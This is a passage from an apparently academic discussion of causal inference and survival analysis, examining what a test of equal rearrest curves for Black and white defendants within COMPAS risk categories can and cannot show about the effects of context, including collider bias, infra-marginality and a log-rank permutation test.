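Deleting the arrow from *U* to τ no longer separates race from rearrest, because the path *D* ⇠⇢ *X* → τ remains open. Black and white defendants in the same category could have different survival curves simply because one group is younger.

This objection does not apply to a weaker version of H0, which holds that nothing linked to race affects rearrest beyond what the category captures. Unlike the literal version, it allows sex to matter within a category, as long as the mix of men and women in each category is the same for both races. If the curves differ and race has no direct effect, this weaker hypothesis is false, and something associated with race affects rearrest but is missing from the category. It could be housing, policing or age.

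The choice of groups also matters because, as *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) points out, only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every possible group. If we divide the people with a score of 30 percent into those who will reoffend and those who will not, the two groups will have very different outcomes. A gap at equal scores is therefore informative only if there is a reason to care about the grouping.

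### How the score can hide an effect of context

Han and colleagues can check whether groups have equal survival curves within a category. This condition is sufficiency applied at every point in time, and it depends on both how the vendor built the score and what happens to people after release. That is why the added decimal in the earlier example could remove a gap without changing anyone's circumstances.

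A result mentioned earlier, Proposition 1 in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, makes this precise. Plečko and Bareinboim consider a score equal to the true probability of the outcome given group *d*, confounders *z* and mediators *w*:

*M*(*d*, *z*, *w*) = P(*Y* | *d*, *z*, *w*)

People in group A with a score of 0.3 may differ in age, record and neighbourhood, but by construction 30 percent of those with each combination have the outcome. The average across all combinations is therefore also 30 percent. The same reasoning applies to group B, so the two groups have the same outcome rate at that score. This argument does not depend on which variables cause the outcome or how strongly.

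The proposition covers a single outcome, such as a new arrest within two years. A survival test compares whole curves, so it could still detect a difference if one group's arrests tended to come earlier in those two years.

Real scores only approximate the true probability. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) limits how far outcome rates can differ between groups at the same score as a result. A score's excess error is its mean squared error minus the lowest error possible for someone who knows both the recorded features and the group. The average distance between a group's outcome rate and the overall rate at the same score is at most four times the square root of this excess. An excess of 0.0001 limits the average distance to 4 percentage points. Any gap at equal scores therefore means that a better prediction was possible from the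 same features plus group membership.

Liu and her co-authors also fitted their own scores to the Broward County records, aiming only for accuracy. These scores came fairly close to sufficiency for various groupings, even when group membership was not an input. The choice of score did not change which neighbourhoods the defendants returned to, so a small gap under a new score is not evidence that neighbourhoods are harmless.

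A score doesn't have to be accurate to satisfy sufficiency. Liu and colleagues note that giving each person their group's average outcome as a score also satisfies it, although this ignores everything else about them. If the averages differ, no members of different groups share a score, so the groups can't be compared at the same score. Elzayn and Goldin address this problem by weighting the gap at each score by how well both groups are represented there, which in this case gives every score a weight of zero.

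#### Example (a): context acts, and the test finds nothing

Suppose a person's chance of rearrest is 40 percent in disadvantaged areas and 20 percent elsewhere, and nothing else affects it. Three quarters of group A and one quarter of group B live in disadvantaged areas. The overall rearrest rates are then 35 percent in group A (0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 20) and 25 percent in group B (0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 20).

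The software looks up each person's area and reports the matching probability. Everyone in a disadvantaged area gets a score of 40 percent, and everyone else gets 20 percent. At each score, the two groups have identical rearrest rates and, if only area affects the timing of rearrest, identical survival curves. A test of H0 will find no difference however many people it includes, even though context has a direct effect of 20 percentage points and accounts for the whole gap between the groups.

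If the arrow from *U* to τ is absent, d-separation implies that the curves must match, but matching curves do not show that the arrow is absent. Here, people with the same score also live in the same kind of area, so comparing them cannot reveal an effect of area. The records would look the same whether the areas or officials' treatment of people with high scores caused the extra arrests.

When the score is less accurate, the effect appears as a gap between the groups at equal scores. If the software records the wrong kind of area for one person in ten, the rates at the higher score become about 39 percent in group A and 35 percent in group B, and the rates at the lower score become about 25 and 21 percent. The gap is 4.3 points at both scores. If the software gives everybody the same score, the gap is the full 10 points. The effect of living in a disadvantaged area is 20 points in all three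 cases, so the gap at equal scores is not a reliable measure of the effect's size.

Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that exploits this property. Black applicants live in zip codes with high default rates, but within each zip code Black and white applicants default equally often. The bank bases its score on zip code alone and ignores income and credit history. The score is calibrated by race, and the bank can use it to refuse loans to nearly all Black applicants, including creditworthy ones. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods.

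#### Why the effect cancels out

Plečko and Bareinboim also split the gap at equal scores into two terms, which shows how a large effect can leave no trace. Their formula applies when there are no confounders, so that any difference between the groups is an effect of group membership. Write *Y*(*d*) and *M*(*d*) for the outcome and the score a person would have as a member of group *d*. The gap

P(*Y* | *D* = 1, *M* = *m*) − P(*Y* | *D* = 0, *M* = *m*)

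is the sum of:

- **Causal term:** P(*Y*(1) | *D* = 1, *M* = *m*) − P(*Y*(0) | *D* = 1, *M* = *m*)
- **Reverse-causal term:** P(*Y*(0) | *M*(1) = *m*) − P(*Y*(0) | *M*(0) = *m*)

The causal term is the effect of group membership on the members of group 1 who have score *m*. The reverse-causal term compares the outcomes that two sets of people would have in group 0: those who would receive score *m* as members of group 1, and those who would receive it as members of group 0. A score's designer can influence this term by changing who receives which score.

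We can apply the formula to example (a) by treating group membership as a cause of where people live, with group A as group 1, and assuming that everybody who would live in a disadvantaged area as a member of group B would also do so as a member of group A. A third of the people in group A with a score of 40 percent would then live in a disadvantaged area even as members of group B. The rearrest rate of all the people in group A with that score would be 26.7 percent if they were members of group B, so the causal term is 40 − 26.7 = 13.3 points. The people who would score 40 percent as members of group B all live in disadvantaged areas and have a rate of 40 percent. The reverse-causal term is therefore 26.7 − 40 = −13.3 points, and the gap is zero.

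Plečko and Bareinboim show that in linear models where the score equals the expected outcome, the two terms always cancel in this way, however strong the effects are. A score that satisfies sufficiency has adjusted for the effect of group membership on the outcome but has not removed that effect.

### How coarse categories can create a gap

The opposite error can arise when a category mixes people with different risks. In example (b), the test rejects H0 although surroundings affect nobody. Suppose the chance of rearrest depends only on age and is 10 percent for older people and 30 percent for younger people. Among people rated low risk, 80 percent of group B and 50 percent of group A are older. The rearrest rate in the low-risk category is then 14 percent in group B (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30) and 20 percent in group A (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30).

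With groups as large as those in ProPublica's low category, a difference of this size would be more than four standard errors from zero, so a researcher would almost certainly reject H0. Rejecting it is correct on the literal reading, because age affects rearrest without going through the category. But housing, work and policing do not contribute to the difference, and better housing would not reduce it. If officials saw the underlying probabilities of 10 and 30 percent, the groups would have the same rearrest rate at each value.

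This problem has long been known in research on discrimination, where it is called infra-marginality. An outcome test compares how often decisions turn out well in each group, for example how often borrowers repay their loans. A bank that applies the same cutoff to everyone may still see different repayment rates across groups, because each group's rate depends on all its borrowers above the cutoff, not only those close to it. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, analysed 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the problem can make such tests misleading in practice. Comparing groups within the broad low COMPAS category can mislead for the same reason.

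Coarse categories can hide differences as well as create them. Corbett-Davies and Goel construct a case in which a decision-maker uses a lower risk cutoff for one group than for another, yet the resulting categories are calibrated. Some members of the first group are jailed while equally risky members of the second go free, and comparing outcomes within categories does not reveal this unequal treatment.

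Coarse categories can explain only a limited gap between groups. If a vendor sorts people by their true risk, everyone in a given category is riskier than everyone in the category below, whatever their group. Corbett-Davies and Goel infer that sorting alone can never shift a group by more than one step on the scale. The two-point difference between women and men on the COMPAS scale is too large for sorting alone to explain, so the score must measure risk differently for the two sexes. The limit is less useful for the low category, which spans four deciles and so allows a substantial gap.

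Han and colleagues partly address the problem by comparing defendants with identical decile scores. They report that the racial gap persists, so pooling the scores from 1 to 4 cannot fully explain it. But a decile can also mix people with different risks, as the comparison between women and men shows. Researchers would have to compare Black and white defendants who also match on age, sex and criminal record to rule out example (b) within deciles.

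## What must be assumed before a test of the null can be read

Matching defendants on age, sex and criminal record would rule out one alternative explanation for a racial gap at equal scores, but others would remain. The same difficulty arises wherever researchers look for a direct effect. They often add the intermediate variable to a regression and see whether the coefficient on the original cause drops to zero. Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs (2026) show in *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* that this check tests several claims jointly. If the coefficient remains nonzero, researchers cannot tell from the data which claim is false.

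### Three claims in one test

Write *X* for measured background, such as age and sex, and *Y*(*d*, *m*) for the outcome a person would have as a member of group *d* with score *m*. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Researchers can check the condition

*Y* ⊥ *D* | *M*, *X*

which is sufficiency among people with the same background. According to Theorem 2 of Huber and colleagues, this condition holds exactly when three claims are all true:

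- **No outside confounding:** *Y*(*d*, *m*) ⊥ *D* | *X*. No unmeasured factor links group and outcome except through the score.
- **Full mediation:** *Y*(*d*, *m*) = *Y*(*m*). The group affects the outcome only through the score.
- **Mediator exogeneity:** *Y*(*m*) ⊥ *M* | *X*. No unmeasured factor affects both the score and the outcome.

The theorem also requires that the group affect the score and that causes run in the expected order, so that neither group nor score affects the background variables. The data must satisfy faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only where the causal diagram implies they are.

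The proof depends on which paths between *D* and *Y* are open among people with the same score. A direct effect of the group is an open path, and an unmeasured factor tied to both group and outcome creates another. An unmeasured factor *V* that affects both score and outcome also creates one, even if *V* is unrelated to the group. This is because the group affects the score too, so the diagram contains *D* → *M* ← *V* → *Y*. The score is a collider on this path, and comparing people with the same score opens it. If the group had no link to the score, the path would not exist and the test could not detect *V*.

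A rejection therefore means that at least one of the three claims is false. In an experiment that randomizes *D*, the design rules out outside confounding, so at least one of the other two claims is false. Nobody randomizes race, so in a study of race any of the three could be false.

An unmeasured factor that affects both group and score does not invalidate the test, as long as it affects the outcome only through them. In simulations with only this kind of confounding, Huber and colleagues' test rejected the null in 5.6 percent of samples of 1,000 people and 4.9 percent of samples of 4,000, close to the 5 percent expected by chance. But even when the data pass the test, researchers cannot tell how much of a group gap the score transmits, because they cannot separate the group's effect on the score from the confounding.

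The test covers only outcomes at the scores people actually received, so it cannot detect a violation that would appear only if, for example, officials had given a high rating to someone they rated low. Huber and colleagues consider such violations unlikely in practice.

### The same condition in medicine

Medical statisticians have used a condition of this form since 1989. Drug trials often measure a surrogate outcome, such as blood pressure, because the outcome that matters, such as death, takes years to observe. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for when a surrogate is good enough. As *Informed decision‐making*, a review of these methods, presents it, the surrogate should capture all of the dependence of the outcome's hazard rate on the treatment:

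λ(*t* | *S*, *Z*) = λ(*t* | *S*)

Here λ is the hazard rate (the rate at which the event occurs at time *t* among people who have not yet had it), *S* is the surrogate, and *Z* is the treatment. If we replace the surrogate with a risk category and the treatment with race, we get the hypothesis that Han and colleagues test in each category, because equal hazards at all times give equal survival curves.

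Later work on the criterion found the same complications that Huber and colleagues describe. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) notes that a treatment with no direct effect can still fail the criterion if the surrogate and the outcome share an unmeasured cause. A treatment that passes may still have a direct effect. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* cites Pearl for the point that comparing patients with equal surrogate values is not the same as fixing the surrogate by experiment. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use. These problems arise even in trials that randomize the treatment, so a study of race and rearrest, which cannot randomize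 race, has weaker grounds for interpreting the test.

### The claims applied to race, score and rearrest

Han and colleagues' diagram has no arrow from race to rearrest, which means they assume full mediation. They test the other two claims. Under H0, only the score affects rearrest, so nothing confounds the relationship between rearrest and either race or the score.

| Claim | An example of how it could fail | Role in the survival test |
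|---|---|---|
| Full mediation | Police stop released people because of their race | Assumed: no arrow from race to rearrest |
| No outside confounding | Black defendants return to areas with fewer jobs, and unemployment leads to arrests | Part of H0 |
| Mediator exogeneity | Impulsive people get higher scores and more new arrests | Part of H0 only if impulsiveness counts as context |

A rejection of the null can be attributed to housing, work, neighbourhood and policing in particular only if no personal characteristic that affects rearrest also affects the risk category or is associated with race. Age, sex and criminal history could violate this assumption, and the main survival test does not adjust for any of them.

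The assumption that race has no direct effect on the outcome is also less secure than it looks, because the recorded outcome is arrest. It is hard to dispute that race does not by itself make anyone reoffend, but an officer who searches a released man because he is Black makes a new arrest more likely without any change in the man's behaviour. This is a direct effect of perceived race on the recorded outcome. Han and colleagues list differences in enforcement after release among the possible contextual channels. That preserves the assumption, but "context" then includes how police react to race, so rejecting the null is no longer specific evidence for the effect of conditions such as housing and work.

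### How equal scores can compare unlike people

Mediator exogeneity is the assumption most likely to cause problems, because its failure can produce a gap between groups that do not differ. Suppose half the people in each of two groups have a trait that raises the chance of reoffending from 10 to 50 percent, so both groups reoffend at a rate of 30 percent. Suppose also that police patrol one group more heavily, so the same conduct more often leads to a recorded arrest, and that the risk score depends only on whether a person has one.

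| | Less policed group | More policed group |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded arrest, among people without the trait | 10% | 30% |
| Recorded arrest, among people with the trait | 50% | 90% |
| Share with the trait, among people with no recorded arrest | 36% | 12.5% |
| Reoffending, among people with no recorded arrest | 24% | 15% |
| Reoffending, among people with a recorded arrest | 43% | 40% |
| Reoffending, whole group | 30% | 30% |

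Of 100 people in the less policed group, 50 lack the trait, and 45 of them have no record. Of the 50 with the trait, 25 have no record. The low-score category therefore contains 70 people, 25 of whom have the trait, which gives the expected reoffending rate of (45 × 10 + 25 × 50) / 70 = 24 percent. In the more policed group, 35 people without the trait and only 5 with it have no record, so the rate is (35 × 10 + 5 × 50) / 40 = 15 percent. Heavy policing gives most people with the trait a record, so a clean record is stronger evidence of low risk in that group.

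With enough data, a test would certainly reject equality at low scores, even though group membership has no direct effect on reoffending here. The trait is equally common in both groups, and policing does not change how anyone behaves after scoring. Only mediator exogeneity fails, because the trait affects both the score and reoffending.

In this example, the more policed group looks safer than it would in a fair comparison. If Black defendants are the more policed group, this bias would hide part of any harm that context does to them, and a gap in the opposite direction would be even more striking. But the direction of the bias depends on whom the extra policing reaches. Suppose officers in the more policed area stop people almost at random, so that 40 percent of people without the trait and 50 percent of people with it have a record. A clean record is then weak evidence about whether a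 person has the trait, and 28 percent of people without a record reoffend, compared with 24 percent in the less policed group. We can't tell the direction of the bias without knowing how closely recorded arrests track conduct in each group.

A similar problem arises with real arrest records. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) compares people in Harris County with similar arrest histories and finds that racial bias in risk assessment instruments looks modest. It also notes that this comparison may be misleading, because the chance that a crime leads to an arrest differs between groups. People with the same number of arrests may therefore have committed different numbers of offences.

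Matching defendants on criminal record can correct for a category that mixes people with different histories, but it may also introduce a new bias. Huber and colleagues' theorem requires background variables that group membership does not affect, and prior arrests do not meet this requirement if policing responds to race. Age is a safer variable to match on, since policing cannot change it.

### Who enters the data

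Selection into such a study is a collider, as is the score. A defendant appears in Han and colleagues' cohort of 8,690 people only after an arrest, a COMPAS assessment in 2013 or 2014, and a release. Each step can select different kinds of people from different groups.

If only people with a recorded arrest enter a database, the numbers above give reoffending rates of 43 and 40 percent inside it, even though the two groups have the same rate in the population. *The Target Study* (Jackson, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule for when this happens. Selection links group and outcome if the ratio between the groups' chances of entering the data differs across levels of a risk factor. Here, among people without the trait, the more policed group is three times as likely to enter (30 against 10 percent), but among people with the trait it is only 1.8 times as likely (90 against 50 percent). If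 heavier policing had raised both chances by the same factor, say from 10 to 15 percent and from 50 to 75 percent, the rates inside the database would be equal.

Research on police violence faces the same issue. A 2019 study by the economist Roland Fryer found racial bias in the use of nonlethal force but no evidence of it in lethal force. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) objects that if police stop Black people more readily, the Black people they stop will on average be less threatening than the others they stop. Equal rates of shooting among stopped people could then conceal bias against Black people. *The role of collider bias in understanding statistics on racially biased policing* (2020) builds a numerical model in which police are more likely to stop, and to use force on, Black people who carry no contraband than comparable white people. Analyzing only the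 people police have stopped hides this bias.

The judge's decision could have a comparable effect among released defendants. If judges demand stronger signs of reliability before releasing a Black defendant, and the score does not capture those signs, released Black defendants will be safer than released white defendants with the same score. A harmful effect of context would then have to exceed this advantage to show up as a gap. Correcting for such selection requires assumptions about how it works. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, warn that without explicit assumptions of this kind, even tests of conditional independence may be invalid.

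Whether this counts as bias depends on the question. Jackson and colleagues give several reasons to include such effects in a measure of disparity. The people in the data may be a population worth studying in its own right, and changing how selection works could reduce the gap. The difference alone is enough for a county that wants to know whether Black defendants with low ratings fare worse after release, but not for a researcher who wants to attribute it to housing or work.

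### A test that allows confounded scores

Kwon and Roth (2026), in *Testing Mechanisms*, do not assume that the mediator is exogenous, so unmeasured factors may affect both the mediator and the outcome. They test only whether, for every person, a cause affects the outcome exclusively through the mediator. The test instead requires a cause that is randomized or as good as randomized, and usually an assumption about the direction in which the cause moves the mediator.

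In one application, Kwon and Roth reanalyse an experiment from Saudi Arabia by Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott. Most of the men in the experiment underestimated how many other men accepted women working outside the home. The experimenters told a randomly chosen group the true figure, then let all the men either sign their wives up for a job-search service or take a gift card. The information increased both sign-ups and the share of wives who applied for jobs three to five months later. Kwon and Roth ask whether the sign-ups explain the whole effect on applications.

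Their argument assumes that the information never discourages a man from signing up. Men then fall into three types: those who always sign up, those who never do, and those who sign up only if informed. In the informed group, only the men who never sign up go without the service. In the uninformed group, the same share of men never sign up, but those who would sign up only if informed also go without it. If the information works only through the service, it makes no difference to the wives of men who never sign up. The share of couples who lack the service and in which the wife applies for a job therefore cannot be higher in the informed group.

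In the data from 284 men, it was higher (*p* = 0.02). Kwon and Roth estimate that the information affected the outcome in at least 11 percent of the couples who would never use the service. The average effect on those couples was between 11 and 18 percentage points, compared with 12 points in the whole sample. The lower bound stays above zero even if the information discouraged up to 7 percent of men from signing up. The argument also holds if the wives of the men who signed up were already keener to work, which would violate mediator exogeneity.

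A second application shows that the choice of test can change the result. In a trial in rural Pakistan, therapy for depressed mothers increased their financial empowerment seven years later. The original researchers suggested that it worked by strengthening support at home, which they measured by a grandmother's presence and the quality of the marriage. Kwon and Roth reject the hypothesis that either factor alone explains the effect, but not that the two together do (*p* = 0.65). Huber and colleagues reject that too (*p* = 0.013). Their test also assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both support and empowerment, and they suggest that resilience or social skills might. Alternatively, the therapy may also work in other ways that Kwon and Roth's test missed. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

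The method does not carry over to race, because race is not randomly assigned. Black and white defendants differ in housing, schooling and wealth before anyone scores them. Kwon and Roth extend their results to causes that are as good as random among people with the same measured characteristics. But a researcher would have to measure everything that links race to rearrest, and the COMPAS records lack those variables.

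Suppose we ignore this problem and treat race as randomly assigned. Suppose also that being seen as Black never lowers anyone's rating, and that the only distinction that matters is between low ratings and higher ones. If race affected rearrest only through the rating, the share of all Black defendants who have both a low rating and a new arrest could not exceed the same share among white defendants. In Han and colleagues' cohort, the share is 9.6 percent for Black defendants (492 of 5,133) and 11.5 percent for white defendants (409 of 3,557), counting everyone without an observed new arrest as not rearrested. Neither this comparison nor the method's others show a violation.

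The test has little power here because 66 percent of white defendants but only 42 percent of Black defendants have low ratings. Kwon and Roth note that their method has more power when the cause changes the mediator only slightly. So even under these generous assumptions, a racial gap among low-rated defendants could come entirely from differences in who receives a low rating.

The method would suit a study that randomizes context instead. If a county awarded housing assistance by lottery before scoring people, researchers could test whether the assistance affected rearrest only through the score. If they grouped the scores into broad categories, Kwon and Roth's test would be valid only if score differences within a category did not affect rearrest.

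### When a test finds nothing

A non-rejection supports H0 only if an effect of context would have shown up. Faithfulness is the assumption that real effects leave a statistical trace. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) illustrates how it can fail with two equations:

- *B* = α*A* + noise
- *C* = β*B* − αβ*A* + noise

If *A* affects *C* both directly and through *B*, and the two effects cancel exactly, *A* and *C* are independent. Similarly, among defendants with the same score, context could make Black defendants more likely to be rearrested while the collider bias described above makes them look safer by the same amount.

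Exact cancellation of this kind would be a coincidence, so variables that are exact functions of others are a more serious threat. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) considers a chain *A* → *B* → *C* in which *A* completely determines *B*. Once we know *A*, we learn nothing more about *C* from *B*, even though *B* is the direct cause. A standard algorithm for inferring diagrams from data would delete both the arrow from *B* to *C* and any link between *A* and *C*, leaving *C* with no causes. *Factored space models* (2024) makes a similar point about a variable that averages several others, much like a risk score calculated from questionnaire answers.

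The earlier example of software that looks up each person's area is a case of this kind, because the score is an exact function of context and differs for each kind of area. An exact function that gives different contexts the same score would not necessarily hide the effect, and COMPAS categories are coarse enough for different contexts to share one. Still, a score can pass the test no matter what causes the outcome, as Plečko and Bareinboim showed for true probabilities that take the group into account. Pfohl and colleagues find that when such a score omits the group, only one of the six causal structures they examine guarantees sufficiency.

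The test also requires overlap, meaning that both groups must include people at each score and, if the analysis adjusts for background, at each combination of score and background. Otherwise the test covers only part of the population. The need for overlap limits how many background variables researchers can add to make mediator exogeneity more plausible. Han and colleagues' high category contains 396 white defendants. Dividing them by three decile scores, two sexes and three age bands would leave an average of 22 in each cell, before any adjustment for criminal record. Statistical models can fill in for missing comparisons, but the result then depends on the model.

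A test on a small sample can also miss a real effect. Huber and colleagues simulated a direct effect that made up 20 percent of the total effect. Their test detected it in 21 percent of samples of 1,000 people and 84 percent of samples of 4,000. They also simulated an unmeasured factor that explained 20 percent of the remaining variation in both the mediator and the outcome. The test detected it in 28 percent of the smaller samples and 74 percent of the larger ones.

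The COMPAS categories differ enough in size to affect how reliably a test detects a gap in each. Han and colleagues have 4,541 people in the low category, 2,337 in the medium and 1,812 in the high. As a rough guide, suppose the true racial gap in rearrest were six percentage points in every category and researchers compared simple percentages at the 5 percent significance level. They would almost always detect the gap among low-rated defendants but miss it about four times in ten among high-rated ones. Rejecting the null only in the low category would therefore be weak evidence that context matters only for people with low ratings.

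In the table, rejecting the null is interpreted as showing that context directly affects rearrest, and failing to reject it as showing that context does not. The table lists how the failure of an assumption weakens each conclusion.

| Assumption | Effect of its failure on a rejection | Effect of its failure on a non-rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Race has no arrow of its own to rearrest | The gap may come from police reactions to race | An effect of race may offset an effect of context |
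| Apart from context, nothing unadjusted affects both score and rearrest | The gap may come from comparing unlike people at the same score | The resulting bias may offset an effect of context |
| Apart from context, nothing unadjusted links race and rearrest except through the score | The gap may come from a difference in, for example, age | That difference may offset an effect of context |
| Race affects the score | The gap still needs an explanation outside the score | Unmeasured causes shared by score and rearrest may go undetected |
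| Overlap: both groups appear at every score | The conclusion covers only the scores that both groups receive | Effects at the other scores remain untested |
| Faithfulness: real effects leave a statistical trace | None | Context may matter even though the score already carries its information |
| Selection into the data does not link race to other causes of rearrest | The gap may come from who entered the data | Selection may hide an effect of context |
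| The sample is large enough | The finding stands, but the estimated gap is probably too large | The result says little either way |

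## The survival test on the COMPAS records

Han and colleagues followed 8,690 Black and white defendants in Broward County after their release from jail and compared how soon members of each group were rearrested. Among people with a low COMPAS rating, Black defendants were rearrested sooner than white defendants, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The study gives weaker evidence about when this gap began and whether there is also a gap among people with higher ratings.

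### The records

ProPublica's two-year table sorts people by whether they had a new arrest, but its survival file also keeps the dates. Berkeley D-Lab's *Chapter 4 Bias in the algorithm*, which reruns ProPublica's analysis, loads 13,419 rows from this file. Each row covers one stretch of time out of jail, with a start day, an end day and a marker for whether a new offence ended it, so someone who goes in and out of jail has several rows. ProPublica fitted its 2016 survival model to 13,344 rows for 10,314 people.

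Han and colleagues use only each person's first period of freedom, which ends with a new arrest, a return to custody for some other reason, or the end of the court records on April 1, 2016. Their cohort has 5,133 Black and 3,557 white defendants, nearly all the defendants of each race in ProPublica's model. A new arrest is one for a criminal offence that led to a jail booking. ProPublica left out traffic tickets, some municipal ordinance violations and arrests for missing a court hearing.

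In the cohort, 2,410 people, or 28 percent, had a new arrest. That is far below the rates of 51 and 39 percent in ProPublica's two-year table, partly because an arrest that follows a return to custody no longer counts. The rates in the table are also too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* estimates that ProPublica's processing error inflated the overall rate by more than 24 percent. A survival analysis avoids that error because it can use people with short follow-up instead of dropping some of them.

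| COMPAS category | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap in share with a new arrest (points) | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1–4) | about 2,180 | about 2,360 | 5.3 | 0.0005 |
| Medium (5–7) | about 1,540 | about 800 | 4.0 | 0.41 |
| High (8–10) | 1,416 | 396 | 2.6 | 0.66 |

The gaps in the table are simple differences in the percentage of defendants with a new arrest, which is higher among Black defendants. In the low category, 492 Black defendants (22.6 percent) and 409 white defendants (17.3 percent) had a new arrest. The *p*-values come from the survival test, which also accounts for how long each person was free.

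### Why a return to custody is a problem

Suppose three defendants rated low risk leave jail on the same day. Police arrest the first for a new offence on day 100. The second misses a probation meeting and goes back to jail on day 60. The third is still free, with no new arrest, when the records end on day 700. We know that the first person's time to rearrest is 100 days, but we know only that the second's is longer than 60 days and the third's is longer than 700. These two times are censored, which means that follow-up ended before the event and gives only a lower bound on its time.

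Survival methods count the second person among those at risk until day 60 and leave them out afterwards. Treating them as someone who never reoffends would understate the group's risk, and treating day 60 as the date of a new arrest would overstate it.

This is accurate only if people who drop out were as likely to have a new arrest as people with the same rating who stayed free. Statisticians call this assumption independent censoring. It may not hold here, since someone who misses probation meetings may also be more likely to reoffend. The assumption matters most in the early months because the records run for at least 15 months after the last COMPAS assessments in the sample, so a person released soon after an assessment who drops out within the first nine months has almost always returned to custody.

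The file may also mix people who returned to jail for different reasons. ProPublica removed people from the count whenever they were incarcerated, and a defendant released before trial can go back to jail to serve a sentence for the original charge. People who returned to serve a sentence could have been more or less likely to reoffend than people who returned because they missed an appointment.

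### The log-rank statistic

By Theorem 3.2, the null hypothesis H0 implies that Black and white defendants in the same category have the same survival curve. Han and colleagues check this with the log-rank test, a standard method in clinical trials for comparing two groups' survival.

The test goes through follow-up one day at a time. On each day with a new arrest, it compares the number of Black defendants arrested with the number to expect if race made no difference:

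expected arrests = all arrests that day × (Black defendants still free / all defendants still free)

Suppose 1,200 Black and 1,800 white low-rated defendants are still free on some day, and five of them are arrested again that day. Black defendants make up 40 percent of those still free, so the expected number of Black defendants among the five arrested is two. If there are actually three, the excess for that day is one. A single day's excess means little, but if it keeps having the same sign, the total grows in that direction.

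The statistic at a horizon *t*, meaning a follow-up time such as 180 days, adds up the daily excesses to that point and divides by the standard deviation the total would have by chance:

*z*(*t*) = Σ(*O* − *E*) / √Σ*V*

*O* and *E* are the observed and expected arrests of Black defendants on each day, and *V* is the variance of that day's excess. If *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the numbers of Black and white defendants still free, *N* is their sum and *A* is the day's total arrests, then

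*V* = *N*₁*N*₂*A*(*N* − *A*) / [*N*²(*N* − 1)]

In the example, *V* is about 1.2. If the two survival curves are the same, *z* at a horizon chosen in advance falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5 percent of the time.

### Testing every horizon at once

Han and colleagues compute *z* at every horizon, so their result does not depend on choosing one year or two. This also helps detect a gap that opens early and later reverses, since the excesses could cancel by the end of follow-up. But each extra look adds another chance of a false alarm. With ten evenly spaced looks at accumulating data and the usual 1.96 cutoff at each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 percent.

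To correct for this, they use the largest deviation of *z* from zero at any horizon as their test statistic. They find out how large it gets by chance with a permutation test, done separately in each risk category:

1. Compute *z* at every horizon from the real records and note its largest deviation.
2. Shuffle the race labels among the people in the category, leaving each person's follow-up time and outcome unchanged.
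3. Recompute *z* at every horizon and note the largest deviation again.
4. Repeat the shuffle 2,000 times and take the value that only 5 percent of the shuffles exceed as the threshold.

If H0 is true, race labels carry no information about what happens to people in the same category, so the real labelling is like one more shuffle. Its largest deviation has at most a 5 percent chance of ranking in the top 5 percent. A false alarm at any horizon requires this deviation to pass the threshold, so the chance of any false alarm during follow-up is also at most 5 percent (Proposition 3.5 of the study). The first horizon at which the real *z* passes the threshold is the **detectability onset**.

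The shuffles move returns to custody along with arrests. They therefore show exactly what chance would produce only if returns also have the same pattern for both races within a category, which is why H0 covers τ′ as well as τ. If only the returns differed by race, the threshold would be slightly off, but this would probably matter little, because *z* would still centre on zero as long as censoring was independent.

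### The result in the low-risk category

In the low category the adjusted *p*-value is 0.0005, about as small as the procedure can return, because at most one of the 2,000 shuffles produced a deviation as large as the real one. Han and colleagues tested three categories, but the *p*-value is adjusted only for the many horizons within each one. Multiplying it by three to account for the categories gives 0.0015, which is still strong evidence. The detectability onset is day 270, about nine months after release.

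A Cox model measures the gap by estimating the ratio between the two groups' hazard rates, assuming that ratio stays constant over time. After adjustment for recorded characteristics, the ratio is 1.25 (95 percent confidence interval, 1.09 to 1.43). So on any given day, a low-rated Black defendant who is still free is about 25 percent more likely to have a new arrest than a comparable white defendant.

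A ratio of 1.25 is a modest difference. If 17.3 percent of white defendants have a new arrest, this ratio implies that about 21 percent of Black defendants do, a gap of nearly 4 points. The unadjusted gap is 5.3 points, so the adjustment probably accounts for some of it. No adjustment made with the COMPAS file can show how much of the remaining gap is explained by housing or income.

### Three checks

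The racial gap persists among people with the same decile score, so the range of scores within the low category cannot fully explain it. But the *p*-value rises to 0.033, which means that if race made no difference within deciles, about one study in thirty would find a result at least this strong.

Comparing people within deciles loses little statistical power when both groups are well represented in each decile, so the weaker result suggests that part of the original gap came from differences in scores within the low category. Correcting for three categories would raise the p-value from 0.033 to about 0.1, and the remaining gap would no longer be significant. That correction is arguably too strict for a follow-up check on a gap already found. Even so, the evidence for a gap among people with the same score is much weaker than the headline p-value of 0.0005 implies.

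Errors in the scores may also have put some people in the wrong category. Han and colleagues altered the scores in the direction that works against their finding, and the test still rejected equal survival curves. This makes it less likely that small scoring errors produced the gap, but it doesn't address a characteristic that the score omits for everybody.

The last check does not assume independent censoring. It is a competing-risks analysis, which treats a return to custody as a separate outcome and estimates the share of each group that has a new arrest first. By this measure, the gap between Black and white defendants in the low category reaches 6.5 percentage points.

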